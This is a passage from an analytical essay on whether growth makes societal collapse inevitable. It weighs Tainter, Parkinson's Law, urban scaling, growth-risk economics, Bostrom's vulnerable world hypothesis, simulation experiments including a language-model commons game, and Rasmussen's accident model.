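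The last stage comes when the reserves are gone. According to *Computing, Complexity and Degrowth* (2025), further complexity then has little effect, and the society can no longer withstand shocks and falls quickly to a simpler level, where adding complexity is worthwhile again. Falling returns on complexity contribute to the collapse by using up the reserves, so that a drought or an invasion the society would once have survived now destroys it.

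Tainter's most famous case is the Western Roman Empire. Conquest paid very well at first. By his figures, the state's budget rose from 100 million to 200 million sesterces after Rome annexed Pergamon, around 130 BC, and Pompey's conquest of Syria raised it to 340 million. Once Rome had taken its rich neighbours, it had to pay for garrisons and governors out of each year's harvest. Emperors paid for emergencies by putting less silver in the coins. The denarius was nearly pure silver under Augustus and less than 5% silver by about AD 270. Taxes rose too, and Tainter argues that by the fifth century many people got so little from the empire that they did not much mind losing it.

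These figures show a government in growing financial trouble, but they do not measure complexity or its marginal return. Plague, civil war and stronger enemies could have ruined the coinage even if the administration was still worth what it cost. The eastern half of the empire, later called the Byzantine Empire, is a harder problem for the theory because it had much the same institutions and outlasted the western half by nearly a thousand years. Tainter later wrote that it lost much of its territory in the seventh century, responded by simplifying its army and administration, and recovered. If he is right, a society can deliberately become less complex, and at least one empire does not meet the fourth condition, that no available correction would have worked.

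*Computing, Complexity and Degrowth* reports Tainter's view that innovation can also change the curve of benefits and delay the fall in returns. In the table, a discovery that raised the benefit from 20√C to 40√C would increase the surplus at a spending of 400 from 0 to 400. Whether such discoveries can go on for ever is a separate question that comes up again with cities.

Bardi, Falsini and Perissi (2018), in *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse*, looked for the falling return on complexity in a simulation. They modelled a society as a food chain of energy stocks, in which the economy draws on natural resources, and measured complexity by the size of a stock called "bureaucracy". The simulated societies declined in various ways, some fast enough to count as collapse, and the relationship between production and bureaucracy was strongly nonlinear. Bardi and colleagues think this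 supports Tainter. The support is limited because the simulated societies also use up their natural resources, which can reduce production even if every official is still useful.

A test of the theory would compare what many societies gained from extra administration, but *A dynamic network model* describes the evidence on complexity and its change over time as scarce. Records of how long states last can show whether old states are more fragile, but not whether falling returns are the reason. As it stands, the theory supports the tendency claim, that societies under pressure drift towards dangerous changes. Evidence that returns stay level in societies that grow more complex for centuries would count heavily against the theory, as would evidence that societies with low returns survive droughts and invasions as often as those with high returns.

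### Offices that grow whatever the workload

Some of Alfvén's survivors blamed the growth of bureaucracy and cited Parkinson's Law. C. Northcote Parkinson, a British historian, had noticed that the staff of the Colonial Office rose from 372 in 1935 to 1,661 in 1954, while the territories it administered shrank. Growth averaged about 6% a year even excluding the war years. Between 1914 and 1928, the number of Admiralty officials rose by about 80%, while ships in commission fell from 62 to 20. He attributed this growth to officials wanting more subordinates and fewer rivals. An overworked official could share the job with a colleague, but the colleague might then compete with him for the next promotion, so he asks for two assistants instead.

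Klimek, Hanel and Thurner (2008), in *Parkinson's Law Quantified*, turned this into an equation. Each year, a junior official has a chance p of promotion, and each promotion brings in r new juniors. A share d of the staff quits, and everyone retires after a fixed number of years. If q is the share of juniors who have reached retirement, the number of juniors is multiplied every year by

λ = (1 − d + (r − 1) × p) × (1 − q)

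The term r − 1 is there because a promotion takes one person out of the junior ranks and brings in r others. In the long run, the whole staff grows at the same rate. It grows exponentially if λ is above 1 and shrinks if λ is below 1.

If the chance of promotion is the same every year, the staff stays the same size when r multiplied by a new recruit's chance of ever being promoted equals 1. With two assistants for each promotion (r = 2), the office grows if more than half of its recruits are eventually promoted. If 1% of the staff quit every year and the rest retire after forty years, the office grows when the yearly chance of promotion is above about 2.2%. At a 5% chance, the staff grows by 3.8% a year. An office that started with 1% of a constant workforce would then employ all of it in a little over 120 years.

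In practice the growth would stop long before that, because somebody has to pay the officials. The equation doesn't account for budgets, finance ministers or voters. It also has no term for the office's work, so it cannot show that the new staff are useless. It does show that a promotion rule can make an office grow even if the workload never changes, and that a different rule can stop the growth. In a further model by Klimek and colleagues, officials become less efficient when they wait too long for promotion, and the best retirement age depends on the shape of the hierarchy. A ministry could adjust all these things without any loss of performance that the model measures.

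Parkinson also thought that committees lose the ability to decide once they have about 20 members. *To how many politicians should government be left?* (Klimek, Hanel and Thurner, 2008) compared the cabinets of 197 countries and territories, which had between 5 and 54 members. Places with larger cabinets tended to have lower human development (a correlation of −0.88, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship), political stability (−0.88) and government effectiveness (−0.73). Average scores fell below the world average at about 20 members.

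These correlations are less impressive than they look. Klimek and colleagues first averaged the scores of all countries with the same cabinet size, which removes most of the differences between individual countries. Causation could also run the other way. A country with deep ethnic divisions may already be unstable, and its leader may enlarge the cabinet to give every group a minister. Klimek and colleagues checked that a country's area and population do not explain the result, but they did not check whether its wealth or ethnic divisions do.

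A simulation shows how a cabinet that has grown too large might go on growing. Simulated members change their minds only when more than 60% of the colleagues they talk to disagree with them, so a bloc of five like-minded neighbours can hold out indefinitely. In cabinets of 10 to 20, each additional member raises the chance of deadlock by about 1.3 percentage points. Above 20, each additional member raises it by only half as much, because the cabinet already has room for several blocs. There is then less reason to refuse anyone a seat.

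In Parkinson's history of British cabinets, the highest council of state grew past 20 members five times between 1257 and 1955. Each time, the council lost its function because it had grown, and the country repaired the damage by giving its work to a new, smaller council. This evidence fits the tendency claim if that claim is about growth and inefficiency, but it does not support the inevitability claim. Even the tendency in Parkinson's Law rests on offices that Parkinson picked because they grew while their work shrank. A sample of offices chosen without knowing the outcome would refute the law if staff numbers followed the workload. The equation would fail if offices above its boundary did not grow.

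### Cities that have to innovate faster and faster

The argument about cities starts from the advantages of size. In *Growth, Innovation, Scaling, and the Pace of Life in Cities* (2007), the physicist Luís Bettencourt and colleagues compared cities of different sizes and found that many quantities vary as a power of the population N. Large cities need fewer petrol stations per person than small ones, but have higher incomes and more patents per person. Total output is roughly proportional to N^β with β above 1, a pattern called *superlinear scaling*. *A Generalized Population Dynamics Model of a City* (Tan, 2016) gives a theoretical value of about 1.17 for β. With this exponent, a city with twice the population produces 2.25 times as much, or about 12% more per person.

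Suppose that a city uses its output first to maintain the people it has and then to add new ones. If Y sets the level of output, R is the yearly cost of maintaining one person and E is the cost of adding one, the population grows at the rate

dN/dt = (Y × N^β − R × N) / E

If β were below 1, maintenance would eventually use up all the output and growth would stop at a maximum size. If β were 1, growth would be exponential. With β above 1, output grows faster than maintenance, so the growth rate keeps rising.

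The consequence is easiest to see if maintenance is small enough to ignore. Take a city that grows by 2% a year at first, with β = 1.17. It needs about 33 years to double. By then, its growth rate has risen by an eighth, so the next doubling takes 29 years and the one after that 26. The tenth takes 11 years and the twentieth three and a half. Because each doubling takes only 89% as long as the one before, infinitely many of them fit into a finite time, which in this case is about 294 years. Mathematicians call the end point a *finite-time singularity*. In general it arrives after

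1 / ((β − 1) × initial growth rate)

years. A city growing at 4% would reach it in half the time.

A city runs out of something it needs well before the date when the equation gives it infinitely many people, and the equation stops holding. Bettencourt and colleagues argued that the city then stagnates or collapses unless a major innovation resets its growth. The reset postpones that date, but the city is now larger and so grows faster under the same equation. Each innovation therefore has to follow more quickly than the one before.

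How much sooner each innovation must come depends on what innovations do to the growth rate. If one arrives whenever the population has grown tenfold, the first in the example comes after 95 years, when the growth rate has risen from 2% to almost 3%. An innovation that left the equation unchanged would not postpone anything. If it lowered the growth rate to 2.4%, the next tenfold increase would take 79 years. If the next innovation again left the rate 20% above its previous starting value, the following tenfold increase would take 66 years. If this pattern continued, all future innovations would have to fit into about 570 years, however many the city needed. But if each innovation returned the rate to 2%, one every 95 years would always be enough. The acceleration therefore depends as much on what is assumed about innovations as on the scaling.

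The singularity itself is also in some doubt. *The hypothesis of urban scaling* (2013) considers output per person that grows with the logarithm of the population instead of a power of it. Growth would still accelerate, but the population would be finite at every date. The two curves are hard to tell apart because, if they match for cities of 100,000 and 10 million people, they differ by only about 8% for a city of one million, far less than real cities of the same size differ from one another.

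The singularity also depends on whether the exponent is really above 1. Tan notes that the exponent is consistent across cities only if researchers draw boundaries that capture how a city functions. *On the scaling of functional spaces, from smart cities to cloud computing* (2016) quotes an exponent for patents of 1.13 across all British cities but 0.99 across small ones. With a margin of error of 0.1 on each figure, the true exponents could be the same, but the equation gives a singularity at 1.13 and not at 0.99.

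A more basic objection is that the exponents come from comparing many cities at one date, whereas the growth equation follows one city through time. Even if Chicago produces more per person than Peoria, Peoria may not become like Chicago as it grows. *Cross-sectional Urban Scaling Fails in Predicting Temporal Growth of Cities* (2019) reports that comparisons between cities do not predict how cities grow over time. Cities also grow largely by attracting people from elsewhere, but all cities taken together cannot grow this way, and the growth rate of the world's population has fallen by more than half since the late 1960s.

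*Superlinear cities, finite limits* (2026) asks whether city size could have a limit even if the benefits of size keep growing superlinearly. Congestion, housing shortages, pollution and crime also increase with size. If the harm they cause grows with a larger exponent than the benefits do, growth slows and the city settles at a finite size without a disaster.

The theory of cities comes closest to the survivors' question, because a city's success determines how soon it must change again. If the exponent stays above 1, costs stay proportional to population, and innovations undo only part of the acceleration, then no city can keep growing indefinitely. Concluding that disaster is inevitable requires the further assumption that a society cannot slow down safely. Long records of individual cities could refute the theory by showing that growth rates do not rise with size or that major innovations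 have not come at shorter and shorter intervals.

### Growth that creates danger and pays for safety

Economists have studied the same race between growth and its dangers with the hazard rate in place of a deadline. In the main model by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, protective measures no longer follow a fixed timetable, because a planner chooses them again at every moment. The hazard rate is

h = h₀ × A^a × x^b

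where A is the level of technology, which also sets the most that society could consume, and x is the share of this maximum that it does consume. It gives up the rest for safety, for example by paying for pandemic detection or banning a risky process. The exponent a measures how strongly technology raises the hazard, and b measures how strongly sacrifice lowers it.

Suppose that a is 1 and b is 2, and technology doubles. If people keep consuming the same share, the hazard doubles. If they halve the share, they consume as much as before, and the hazard falls to half its previous level. This works because b is larger than a. Otherwise, a society could lower the hazard only by consuming less and less, and eventually nothing, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard as another way of destroying civilisation. An early version of their paper has a similar result, in which catastrophe is unavoidable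 if risk grows too strongly with the size of the economy and the returns to research diminish too rapidly.

When safety is affordable, the outcome depends on whether people want to buy it. That depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If γ is 1, a 1% rise in consumption is worth as much to a rich society as to a poor one. If γ is 2, the same 1% rise is worth half as much once consumption has doubled. The higher γ is, the more a society spends on safety as it grows richer.

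| Value of γ | Hazard in the long run, under the best policy | Chance of lasting survival |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Settles at a constant level above zero | None |
| Exactly 1 | Falls in proportion to 1/t | None |
| Above 1 | Falls by a roughly constant percentage each year | Positive |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with γ = 1.5, which they take as a central estimate from macroeconomics. Their simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. The hazard reaches about 0.1% a year today, keeps rising until about the middle of this century and then declines. The chance of surviving forever from today is about 65%. They assumed the 0.1% figure, taking it from the climate economist Nicholas Stern, so the 65% illustrates the model and is not a forecast.

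With the same settings, technology would allow consumption to grow by 2% a year in the long run, but in the model it grows by only 0.8%, because safety takes an ever larger share. The hazard falls by only 0.4% of its value each year. This society does work only through change, because it lasts only if it never stops modifying itself, but these changes make lasting survival possible.

Safety spending would still be needed if the hazard rose more gently with growth. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models two such hazards. One rises with the logarithm of consumption, so exponential growth adds the same small amount to it every year, and the other never exceeds a fixed ceiling. Both assumptions still lead to sharp warnings about extinction.

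The philosopher David Thorstad criticised the early version of the hopeful result because in it consumption drives the risk, while in practice technology is more likely to drive the most worrying risks. A *Summary* of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward* adds that without the link to consumption, the model gives no strong reason to expect the risk to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the later version answers him, because in it technology raises the hazard directly.

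Competition is a harder objection to answer. One participant in a 2019 online discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, pointed out that fear of conquest can make states spend money on dangerous technology however rich they are. Unlike a single planner, who weighs the danger to everyone, a state in an arms race weighs mainly the danger to itself. The firms that cut their stocks and left their customers with the risk had the same incentive. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume the best policy and accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their conclusion.

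It also matters whether the danger comes from having a technology or from introducing it. Nuclear weapons are dangerous every year that they exist, while a risky experiment is dangerous once. If all the danger came from new experiments, a society that stopped running them would be perfectly safe, and the claim that it has to keep changing would be false. The business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) overlooks this when it concludes from the paper that slowing down "does not reduce long-term risk". Yet 2PM quotes a passage from the paper's 2025 version which says that faster growth can increase the risk from experiments, although the safest growth rate is typically still above zero.

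In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones imagines an artificial intelligence that raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of causing human extinction. Society can stop using it at any time and keep the gains. It should stop once a year of life is worth more than the extra growth. In this example, that happens when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, compared with about six times in the United States today.

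With γ = 1, society stops after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is about one in three. With γ = 2, it stops after four and a half years, with 57% more consumption and a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should never start, whichever value γ has. Jones says he made up both yearly risk figures. His example still shows that a society could bring about its own destruction without making a mistake, if it cares enough about growth to accept the gamble. This supports the possibility claim, but as an argument about a model, not a documented case.

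In these models, disaster is inevitable under some parameter values and avoidable under others, so the dispute is about which values are realistic. Evidence on γ and on safety spending can help. The hopeful version would be less plausible if countries did not spend a larger share of their income on safety as they became richer, or if the extra spending had stopped reducing deaths and accidents. The hazard of extinction is much harder to estimate because there are no past human extinctions to count.

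### An invention that the world could not survive

Wealth protects a society only if somebody can use it to prevent the disaster. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers inventions so destructive and easy to use that the usual forms of prevention would fail. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

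Bostrom's main example is an imaginary history in which a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass are enough to make an atomic bomb. Physicists could not have kept the secret for long, and no government could have collected all the glass and batteries. Among millions of people with the means to destroy a city, a few would have done it. Real atomic bombs require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which is difficult and expensive to produce. Nobody knew that bombs would be hard to make before physicists worked out the physics, so Bostrom thinks humanity was lucky.

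Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves the *semi-anarchic default condition*. In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, and the world has no reliable way to solve global problems when vital national interests are involved. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. By devastation, Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts for over a decade.

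Bostrom says the hypothesis does not imply that civilisation is doomed, because a world with far stronger policing and global government might draw a black ball and survive. He leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it doesn't.

The long run of white and grey balls does little to settle that. If one major invention in a thousand were black, and the draws were independent, a civilisation would still have a 61% chance of making 500 major inventions without a black one. The apparent absence of other civilisations in the galaxy is no better evidence, since they may all destroy themselves or there may never have been many. Nielsen (2023) opens his notes on the hypothesis with a 1978 passage in which the astronomer Carl Sagan calls such despair premature.

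This way out has problems too. The world would need surveillance good enough to stop almost any small group, and in some of Bostrom's scenarios that surveillance would have to be in place before the invention arrives. A government with such powers could become a tyranny that nobody can remove. Harsh surveillance could also turn more people against society, adding to the group it is supposed to stop. And a single world system would be a single copy in Eubanks's sense, like the network in Alfvén's story. More targeted measures avoid some of these problems. For example, Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs a machine for it.

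The hypothesis supports a conditional form of the inevitability claim, which applies to societies in the semi-anarchic condition. Alfvén's survivors never defined the kind of society they meant. But the hypothesis is very hard to refute. A counterexample would be a world that had developed every important technology, kept its weak policing and divided governments, and come to no great harm, and nobody can observe such a world in advance. People can still test each suspected black ball by finding out how easy the weapon is to make and whether any defence works against it.

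## Experiments with people, microbes and simulated societies

Researchers can rerun a small artificial world with one invention left out, which nobody can do with the real world. They can put dozens of people in charge of the same overgrazed pasture, or grow the same bacteria with more or less food. If most runs end badly and a few don't, the difference between them suggests what a correction would have to change.

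*Human error in complex problem solving and dynamic decision making* (Dörner and Güss, 2022) gives another reason to use simulations. Accident studies are distorted by hindsight and seldom cover cases that ended well, whereas researchers running a simulation record decisions before anyone knows how they will turn out. But the researchers also build the simulated world, so they can choose how common disaster is in it.

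### Prosperity and famine in Tanaland

Dietrich Dörner, a German psychologist, asked whether human thinking is good enough for the complicated world people have built. He opened a lecture, *Denken und Handeln in Unbestimmtheit und Komplexität* (1983), with an extinct giant deer whose antlers were about three metres wide. In his account, the antlers were a powerful weapon but caught in the undergrowth, which made the deer easy prey. The deer is a simple example of the survivors' question, but Dörner used it as a parable and gave no evidence about how it really died out. His evidence came from computer simulations in which volunteers ran a society and saw the results.

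The best known of these is Tanaland, a fictional region of Africa, from Dörner and Reither (1978), *Über das Problemlösen in sehr komplexen Realitätsbereichen*. Players had the powers of a dictator and were asked to make the inhabitants better off. They could fertilise fields, irrigate orchards, build dams and roads, and improve medical care. In each of six planning sessions over ten simulated years, they could introduce any number of measures and cancel or change earlier ones.

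The blog post *The Logic of Failure* (2011), which summarises Dörner's book of the same name, describes the typical course of the game. Everything went well for the first three sessions. Players improved the food supply and medical care, more children were born, fewer people died, and life expectancy rose. Famine typically broke out in month 88, a little over seven years in. The farming population fell below its original level, the herds died, and by the end the land was barren. One player, however, finished with a stable population and a much better life for the villagers.

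The blog post *Sim City* (2022) quotes Dörner's explanation that catastrophe was "inevitable" because the food supply grew by a steady amount while the population grew exponentially. Suppose a region has 800 people and produces enough food for 1,000. Each year, production rises by enough to feed another 100 people, and the population grows by 10%. The surplus would feed 200 more people at the start, 235 after three years and 212 after five. After nine years it would feed only 14, and after ten there would be a shortage. A player who checked the surplus in the fifth year would find it slightly larger than at the start.

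This trajectory was hidden, but anyone who looked at the growth of the population as well as the surplus could have worked out roughly when the food would run out. According to *The Logic of Failure*, players could get all the information they needed, but most never asked for it. The same was true of the other ways to ruin Tanaland, which were pumping out the limited groundwater and letting the herds grow until they stripped the pasture. In a related simulation of semi-nomadic cattle herders, which Dörner (1990) describes, deep wells and tsetse fly control allowed the herds to grow sharply, and overgrazing and famine followed.

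So the catastrophe was inevitable only for players who did not change their policies. Of the four conditions for inevitability, Tanaland meets the first, since the early gains were real, and the third, since the measures behind them made famine more likely. It fails the other two. The player who reached stability had the same powers and information as everyone else, and his villagers were better off than at the start, so his success alone shows that prosperity did not require the famine.

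Dörner's team built the Tanaland simulation so that most people would fail, because they wanted to study how people go wrong. The results show that intelligent people with good intentions can produce prosperity followed by famine. The high failure rate can't be used to estimate how often this happens in real countries, where a minister of agriculture has colleagues, newspapers and more than six chances to change course.

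### What the better players did

Dörner compared good and bad players most closely in another simulation, where they ran Lohhausen, a fictional small town in central Europe, for ten simulated years. The good players worked out what a vague goal such as "better housing" meant and then kept to their priorities from one session to the next. The bad players dealt with whatever problem was most visible and dropped it when another caught their attention.

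The good players also made more decisions, and they supported each main measure with several smaller ones, such as a plan to pay for a building programme. They checked more often whether their approach was working. As the game went on, they asked fewer but more detailed questions than the bad players. Bad players were more likely to become aggressive or avoid the problem. When production fell, some threatened to execute factory workers for sabotage, and one response to a simulated famine was that people should tighten their belts and suffer for their grandchildren.

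These differences may partly result from success. A player whose town is thriving can follow a plan, while a player with riots and an empty treasury has to jump from one emergency to the next. Dörner found that successful and unsuccessful players asked much the same questions at the start and diverged only later, which fits this reading. To find out which came first, a researcher would have to teach some players the good habits and see whether they did better.

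Dörner's team tried something close to that. Players who were taught how to deal with complex systems thought the instruction had helped, and they could discuss their failures in better terms, but they performed no better than players without it. Practice with complex systems did help. In another comparison, fifteen senior managers from large firms did significantly better than fifteen students on every measure. The team couldn't tell whether the managers had learned the skill or had become managers because they already had it. Practice is hard to rely on against the disasters that worried Alfvén's survivors, since a society that has lost most of its people in the first attempt may not get a second.

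### Overuse when one person owns everything

The players in Tanaland may have failed because they had so many things to manage at once. The Norwegian economist Erling Moxnes used a much simpler problem, a reindeer district with too little lichen, the reindeer's winter food. He also ruled out the usual explanation for overgrazing, which economists call the *tragedy of the commons*. On a shared pasture, a herder who adds an animal gets all of the profit and bears only part of the damage, so everyone adds animals until the grass is gone. In Moxnes's experiments, each person had sole control and bore all of the damage.

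In *Crisis Management of a Renewable Resource*, Moxnes asked 48 people to set the number of reindeer in the Norwegian county of West Finnmark for twelve years. Earlier overgrazing had destroyed most of the lichen, and the goal was to earn as much as possible over the long run. All 48 allowed too many reindeer. On average they earned 342 million kroner out of a possible 1,184 million, or 29%, and half of them earned less than 10%. The best result was 7% below the maximum.

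It's easy to see how a careful person can get this wrong. Lichen grows back slowly when there is little of it left. Suppose it covers L% of the ground it could cover, and each year it regrows by

0.4 × L × (1 − L/100)

percentage points. At 10% cover, it regrows by 3.6 points a year. If the herd eats 8 points and the manager cuts the herd by a quarter, the animals still eat 6, and the lichen goes on shrinking. The cut seems to have failed. If the manager instead removed the whole herd for six years, the lichen would recover to about 50% cover, where it regrows by 10 points a year and can feed more animals than the original herd. Saving the herd means first doing without it, which few people would think of.

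Moxnes concluded that most people saw the problem as static, with a certain number of reindeer going with a certain amount of lichen. Those who did better followed a simple rule of cutting the herd when the lichen shrank, with a delay of about a year and a half. In the example above, that rule would eventually stop the decline, but it could leave the manager permanently with a small herd on a poor pasture.

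Moxnes also gave half of the participants exact figures for how much lichen grows back at each level of cover. They earned 43% of the maximum on average, compared with about 15% for the others. In the third and fourth years, 10 of these 24 people reduced their herds to a level consistent with the best policy, but only one of the other 24 did. An explanation of how the system worked, without the figures, made no significant difference. He thought the figures would have helped less if he had presented them as very uncertain, as they would be for a real pasture.

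His fishery experiment had a milder result. In *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons*, 83 people, most of them from Norway's fisheries sector, each managed an identical simulated stock of previously unfished fish, again with exclusive rights. On average they built 60% more fishing capacity than they needed and reduced the stock to 15% below its best level. Starting with an unfished stock may encourage this, because early catches are large but cannot last, and the boats are still there when catches shrink.

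The two experiments are strong evidence that misunderstanding alone can cause overuse. They do not show that misunderstanding matters more than conflicts of interest in real fisheries, where both are present, and the experimental fishery did not collapse. The far heavier losses in the reindeer experiment suggest that misunderstanding does the most harm when a resource is already in poor condition, but the two tasks also differed in other ways. The reindeer managers could make only twelve decisions, and most of them made the damage worse with the first few.

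### Bacteria that grow until they die

Bacteria too can destroy themselves by doing well, even though they cannot misunderstand anything or make selfish plans. In *Ecological suicide in microbes*, Ratzke, Denk and Gore (2018) studied soil bacteria of the genus *Paenibacillus*, which acidify the liquid they live in as they feed. A few bacteria do little harm, but a dense population makes the liquid so acidic that all of them soon die.

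Better growing conditions can therefore kill the population, and an antibiotic can save it by keeping its numbers down. Suppose each cell releases a fixed amount of acid, and the liquid can absorb the acid from 100 million cells before it becomes deadly. Food for 150 million cells then leads to extinction, while food for 80 million lets the population survive. A chemical that neutralises acid can also prevent extinction, because it raises the number of cells the liquid can support.

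Of the experiments here, this one comes closest to supporting the claim that disaster is inevitable. Under the wrong conditions, growth directly raises the danger, and the bacteria die unless something outside them intervenes. Ratzke, Denk and Gore found the same effect in a wide variety of microbes. But the effect depends on the conditions, and the same bacteria survive if they grow more slowly.

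Bacteria in a flask are also very different from a society. They have no government that could notice the acid and ration the food. The flask usually holds only one species, while in soil one organism's waste may be useful to another. For instance, *Serratia marcescens* makes its surroundings more acidic and uses up much of the oxygen, and both changes may help *Lactobacillus plantarum* to grow after it, according to *Modifying and reacting to the environmental pH can drive bacterial interactions*. An experiment meant to vary one thing may therefore vary several, since changing the number of bacteria may change both the acidity and the oxygen.

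### Five language models and a lake

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, can talk and bargain, so researchers can build small societies out of them and run the same scenario many times. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built one such simulation, GovSim, in *Cooperate or Collapse*. In one version, five copies of a model play fishermen who share a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, then see what everyone caught and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but die out if fewer than 5 tons are left. The other versions use the same arithmetic but replace the lake with a pasture or with a river that factories pollute.

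The five fishermen can catch 10 tons each per month indefinitely. If they catch 11 tons each, 45 tons remain after the first month and grow back to 90. The third month starts with 70 tons and the fourth with 30, and the fishermen then empty the lake. Their catches are 10% higher for three months, but their total for the year is 195 tons instead of 600.

Piatti and colleagues ran each model fifteen times, five times in each version. They counted a run as a success if the resource lasted twelve months.

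| Model | Successful runs out of 15 | Average survival in months |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 | 9.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 3 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 3.9 |
| Eight others | 0 | 1.0 to 1.8 |

Most of the weaker models used up the whole resource in the first month. These runs do little to answer the survivors' question, because the society never worked well. The runs that lasted several months before failing are closer to what Alfvén described.

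When Piatti and colleagues stopped the more successful models from talking, the agents overused the resource by 22% more. In a separate test, models that had to choose a catch without discussion chose a sustainable one at most 30% of the time. The researchers also added a selfish newcomer to a group of four GPT-4o agents after the group had spent three months settling on a limit. The success rate fell from 53% to 33%, a difference of only three runs that could easily be chance, but the average catch also fell by almost half. In one run, the group talked the newcomer into taking less.

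The most effective correction was a single sentence in each agent's memory saying that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the next month. It lengthened survival by an average of four months. Piatti and colleagues took the idea from moral philosophy, where "What if everybody did that?" is an old test of whether an action is right. They think most models fail because they cannot foresee the effects of everyone's greed, and *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) also considers this explanation. But the sentence also included the sustainable amount, so the agents may simply have benefited from knowing the number, as Moxnes's reindeer managers did. Testing the question without the number would show which mattered.

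By 2026, researchers were studying institutions as well as individual choices. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) examines self-government in a GovSim commons and cites work by Faulkner and colleagues on elected leaders, Dante on penalties, and Ren and colleagues on reputation as a solution to "cooperation collapse". The 2024 success rates are weak evidence about current models, which reason far better. Models that reasoned better lasted longer in GovSim, so collapse has probably become rarer, at least in the original version of the game. This is an extrapolation, though, and better reasoning would not by itself stop an agent from taking more than its share.

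These results are direct evidence about language models but only a rough guide to people. Five copies of one model are much more alike than five fishermen, and they don't go hungry or have social ties outside fishing. They have also learned from human writing, some of which discusses this problem. Groups of people have managed shared fisheries and pastures for long periods with rules they made themselves, so a model that empties the lake in a month represents them poorly. The simulation is more useful for choosing which arrangements to test on people.

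### Which corrections worked, and who could make them

Some change prevented or reduced the damage in each of these experiments. Few of the human participants found it on their own, and the strongest model in GovSim found it in about half of its runs. For the bacteria, the person who prepared the flask had to make the change.

For the players and the agents, the safe course yielded more over the whole period. The fishermen in GovSim catch three times as much in a year if they stop at 10 tons each. This counts against the second condition, that good performance requires dangerous changes. The condition seems more plausible over a short period because the dangerous course often yields more at first. A manager who has to show results in the third month would choose 11 tons. The bacteria are different because their growth causes the danger, and a population can survive only by growing less.

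Exact information about limits helped people manage reindeer and probably helped language models manage fish. General advice did little for Dörner's players, and explaining the system did little for Moxnes's. The tasks differ too much to establish a firm rule. If the pattern holds elsewhere, it is a problem for societies, which seldom know the exact limit of a new technology or institution before reaching it.

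The experiments also leave out most of politics. Dörner's players had dictatorial power and Moxnes's managers were sole owners, so anyone who understood the problem could act immediately, without getting past officials like those who apparently blocked the maintenance bill in Alfvén's story. Only the agents in GovSim had to persuade others, and the five agents in each group were copies of the same model. To test the political version of the inevitability claim, an experiment would have to give some participants a reason to oppose the correction and the power to stop it, then count how often the others still made the correction in time.

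## What accident investigations show about organisations

Unlike the people in those experiments, some people in most large organisations have both a reason to oppose a correction and the power to stop it. After a serious accident, investigators can read their letters and budgets and ask them what they knew. The resulting reports are among the most detailed accounts of how working organisations become dangerous.

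### How ordinary savings lead towards an accident

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, drew on several decades of research into industrial risk at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark. He pictured a job as a space with three boundaries. The firm goes bankrupt beyond the first, the staff have more work than they can manage beyond the second, and the work is unsafe beyond the third. People have a good deal of freedom within these boundaries, because no written procedure covers every situation, and they keep trying small variations. Managers steadily push for lower costs, which keeps the firm away from bankruptcy, and workers steadily look for easier ways to do the job, which keeps them away from overload. Both pressures move the work towards the safety boundary.

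This drift is hard to notice where there are several protections against the same accident. Suppose a ferry has three independent protections, each of which fails on one trip in a hundred. All three fail together on one trip in a million, so a ferry that makes 300 trips a year has an accident about once in 3,300 years. If the crew stops using one protection to save time, the ferry has an accident about once in 33 years, and the crew still has about three chances in four of going ten years without one. If another department gives up a second protection for its own reasons, the ferry has about three accidents a year. Rasmussen argued that the safety of one person's shortcut depends on shortcuts that other people have taken, often without telling anyone.

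Rasmussen's main example was the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. Added equipment, overloaded lorries and excess passengers had made the ship less stable. The company had transferred the ship to Zeebrugge, where the crew had to dock differently, and managers were pushing to save time. The people who made these decisions worked in different places, and none of them could see the whole situation. Rasmussen found the same pattern in court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl. He thought that if the slip that triggered such an accident had been prevented, another slip would have triggered it later.

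Some of Alfvén's survivors reasoned the same way when they said a sound society would have survived a run of bad luck. Rasmussen may well be right about the *Herald*, but he worked backwards from accidents. He did not compare ferry companies under strong and weak pressure, or measure how fast their working practices changed. His model gives a plausible mechanism for the tendency claim but does not show how far organisations usually drift.

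Rasmussen thought the drift could be stopped. Wider margins may not help, because people tend to use them up, as some drivers do when their cars get better brakes. Safety campaigns counter the pressure to save, but only while they last. Rasmussen preferred to make the boundary visible and let people practise near it. He thought this might even make work more efficient, because people can safely work closer to a boundary they can see. If so, good performance doesn't require the dangerous kind of change.

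### Why cutting maintenance pays at first

In Rasmussen's model, losing a protection may not affect output. In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, Repenning and Sterman (2001) studied savings that do reduce output, but only after a delay. They called the result the *capability trap* and based the idea on more than a dozen case studies of firms.

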